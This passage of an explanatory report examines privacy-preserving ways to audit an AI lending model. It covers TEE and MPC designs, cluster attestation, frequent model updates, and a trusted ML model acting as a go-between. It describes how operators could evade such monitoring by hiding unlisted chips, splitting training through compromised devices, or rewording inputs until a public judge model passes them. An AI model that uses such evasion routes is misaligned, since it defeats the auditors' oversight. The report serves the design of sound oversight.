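Splitting the secrets among TEEs gives stronger protection. The lender could split its decisions, and the agency its labels, into secret shares held by an Intel machine at one cloud company and an AMD machine at another. The two machines would then run the weekly check under MPC. Attestation shows that both machines run the agreed protocol, and the two companies can't pool their shares without breaking their hardware. The table shows what happens in each design if an attacker breaks one TEE.

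| Design | Secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One TEE does everything | Exposed | May be false |
| HE on a server, key in one TEE | Exposed | May be false |
| Same program in two TEEs, results must agree | Exposed | A false result is noticed |
| Semi-honest MPC between two TEEs | Safe if the attacker only reads data | May be false |
| MPC secure against malicious parties, between two TEEs | Safe | A false result is noticed |

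If an attacker breaks both TEEs, none of the designs protects the secrets or the result, so the two machines need different owners and locations as well as different makers. A flaw in the monitoring program could also defeat every design in the table.

The last design is probably practical for the weekly check, because the calculation is small. It would be as slow as MPC for a language model, with a little more delay from the TEEs.

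### Clusters with thousands of chips

A large AI system may run on thousands of chips, and an attestation from one of them provides little evidence about the rest. Jin and colleagues measured 5 milliseconds for checking one attestation, and at that speed a verifier could check 10,000 in less than a minute. It is harder to confirm that the list of chips is complete, since an operator could leave out machines that run something else.

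O'Gara and colleagues explain why the hardware doesn't easily reveal this. A network card or switch can detect the devices directly connected to it, but not the layout of the whole cluster. Management software can show more of the layout, but the operator may be able to tamper with the software.

They suggest encrypting all data sent between chips and controlling who gets the keys, so that an unlisted chip can't take part. In their report, they expected future chips to encrypt the direct links between GPUs, and the eight-GPU machine in Asad and Grunseid's tests already did so. A cluster would need the same protection between machines, and a secure way to replace chips that fail.

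A developer could still divide the training of a model between two clusters that appear to be separate. Each would train on part of the data, and a few compromised devices could carry the averaged updates between them. The developer would need to tamper with only those few devices, and every other chip would give a correct attestation. Checking the training data is also hard because each GPU may see only part of it.

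Machines missing from the record are easier to detect when the system serves customers. If every answer must carry a signature from a listed chip, customers or the auditor can reject answers from any other chip. KNOX's single attestation for a whole run could reduce the number of signatures to check, but it covers only the machines that took part in the record. During training, nobody outside the company receives the intermediate results, so inspectors would need another way to look for missing machines.

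### Models that change often

Each new version of a model can require the operator to repeat part of the set-up. The operator has to publish a new commitment and, under MPC or HE, share or encrypt the new weights. In Liu and Zhang's test, encryption increased the size of a model from 176 kilobytes to 435 megabytes. Guo and colleagues' method also needs thresholds for deciding which answers look suspicious. They set these using 200 sample questions from each of three datasets, and a new model may need different thresholds.

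Designers can avoid some of the set-up after a model update by separating the program from the model. If an attested program loads the weights as data and reports their hash, the auditor doesn't have to review the program again when only the weights change. An operator can also announce updates at fixed times so the auditor can prepare. A monitor that only counts decisions needs no new set-up, apart from recording which version made each decision.

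Frequent updates also make the results harder to interpret. If the lender changed its model every day, each version would make only about 143 decisions. Chance alone would give the approval gap a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, compared with 3.2 for a full week. The monitor could still judge the lender's decisions over the week, but it could not determine whether any one version was unfair.

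### A trusted model as the go-between

Some questions, such as whether a company handles personal data securely, are too vague to write as a formula. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google, 2025) proposes giving such questions to a machine-learning model that acts as the trusted third party. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. In the paper's example, a regulator wants to know whether a business handles personal data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only yes or no. The regulator never sees the code, and each answer reveals at most one bit.

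The proposal depends on three assumptions:

- The model keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- Information can enter and leave only in the agreed ways, and the parties can verify this.
- The model is capable of the task and does it honestly.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that these are only partly achievable today. A TEE could enforce some of them, but users of current GPUs may have to switch the power off between sessions to be sure that nothing remains in memory. They also accept that the guarantees are heuristic, while those of cryptography rest on mathematical proofs. However, the parties can use the system for tasks that are impractical with cryptography.

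This could help with the lender's rejections, where someone has to judge whether the stated reason fits the applicant's file. Chiesa and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem concerns a verifier who must not see the secret. Here the model has access to everything, and the parties trust it to reveal only the answer.

Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random graphs and asked whether a proposed colouring of each was valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. The model answered correctly only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it accepted, 83% were valid, but it accepted only 14% of the valid ones. This is weak evidence against their proposal today, because current models are far more capable and a short program can solve the task. The model was more often able to write a correct checking program than to check a colouring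 itself. A regulator could therefore have a model write the check, then review the code and run it under MPC or in a TEE.

A monitor may not need perfect judgements. Suppose tests on files with known answers show that the model flags 80% of inadequate reasons and 5% of adequate ones. If it flags 125 of 1,000 rejections, the auditor can estimate that about 100 had inadequate reasons, without knowing exactly which ones.

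Deliberate manipulation is a greater problem than ordinary mistakes. If the model is public, the lender can try different wordings on its own copy until inadequate reasons pass. The error rates from the auditor's tests would then no longer apply. Keeping the model secret makes this harder, but gives the parties less opportunity to examine what they are trusting. The approach is therefore better suited to selecting cases for human review than to deciding whether to fine the lender.
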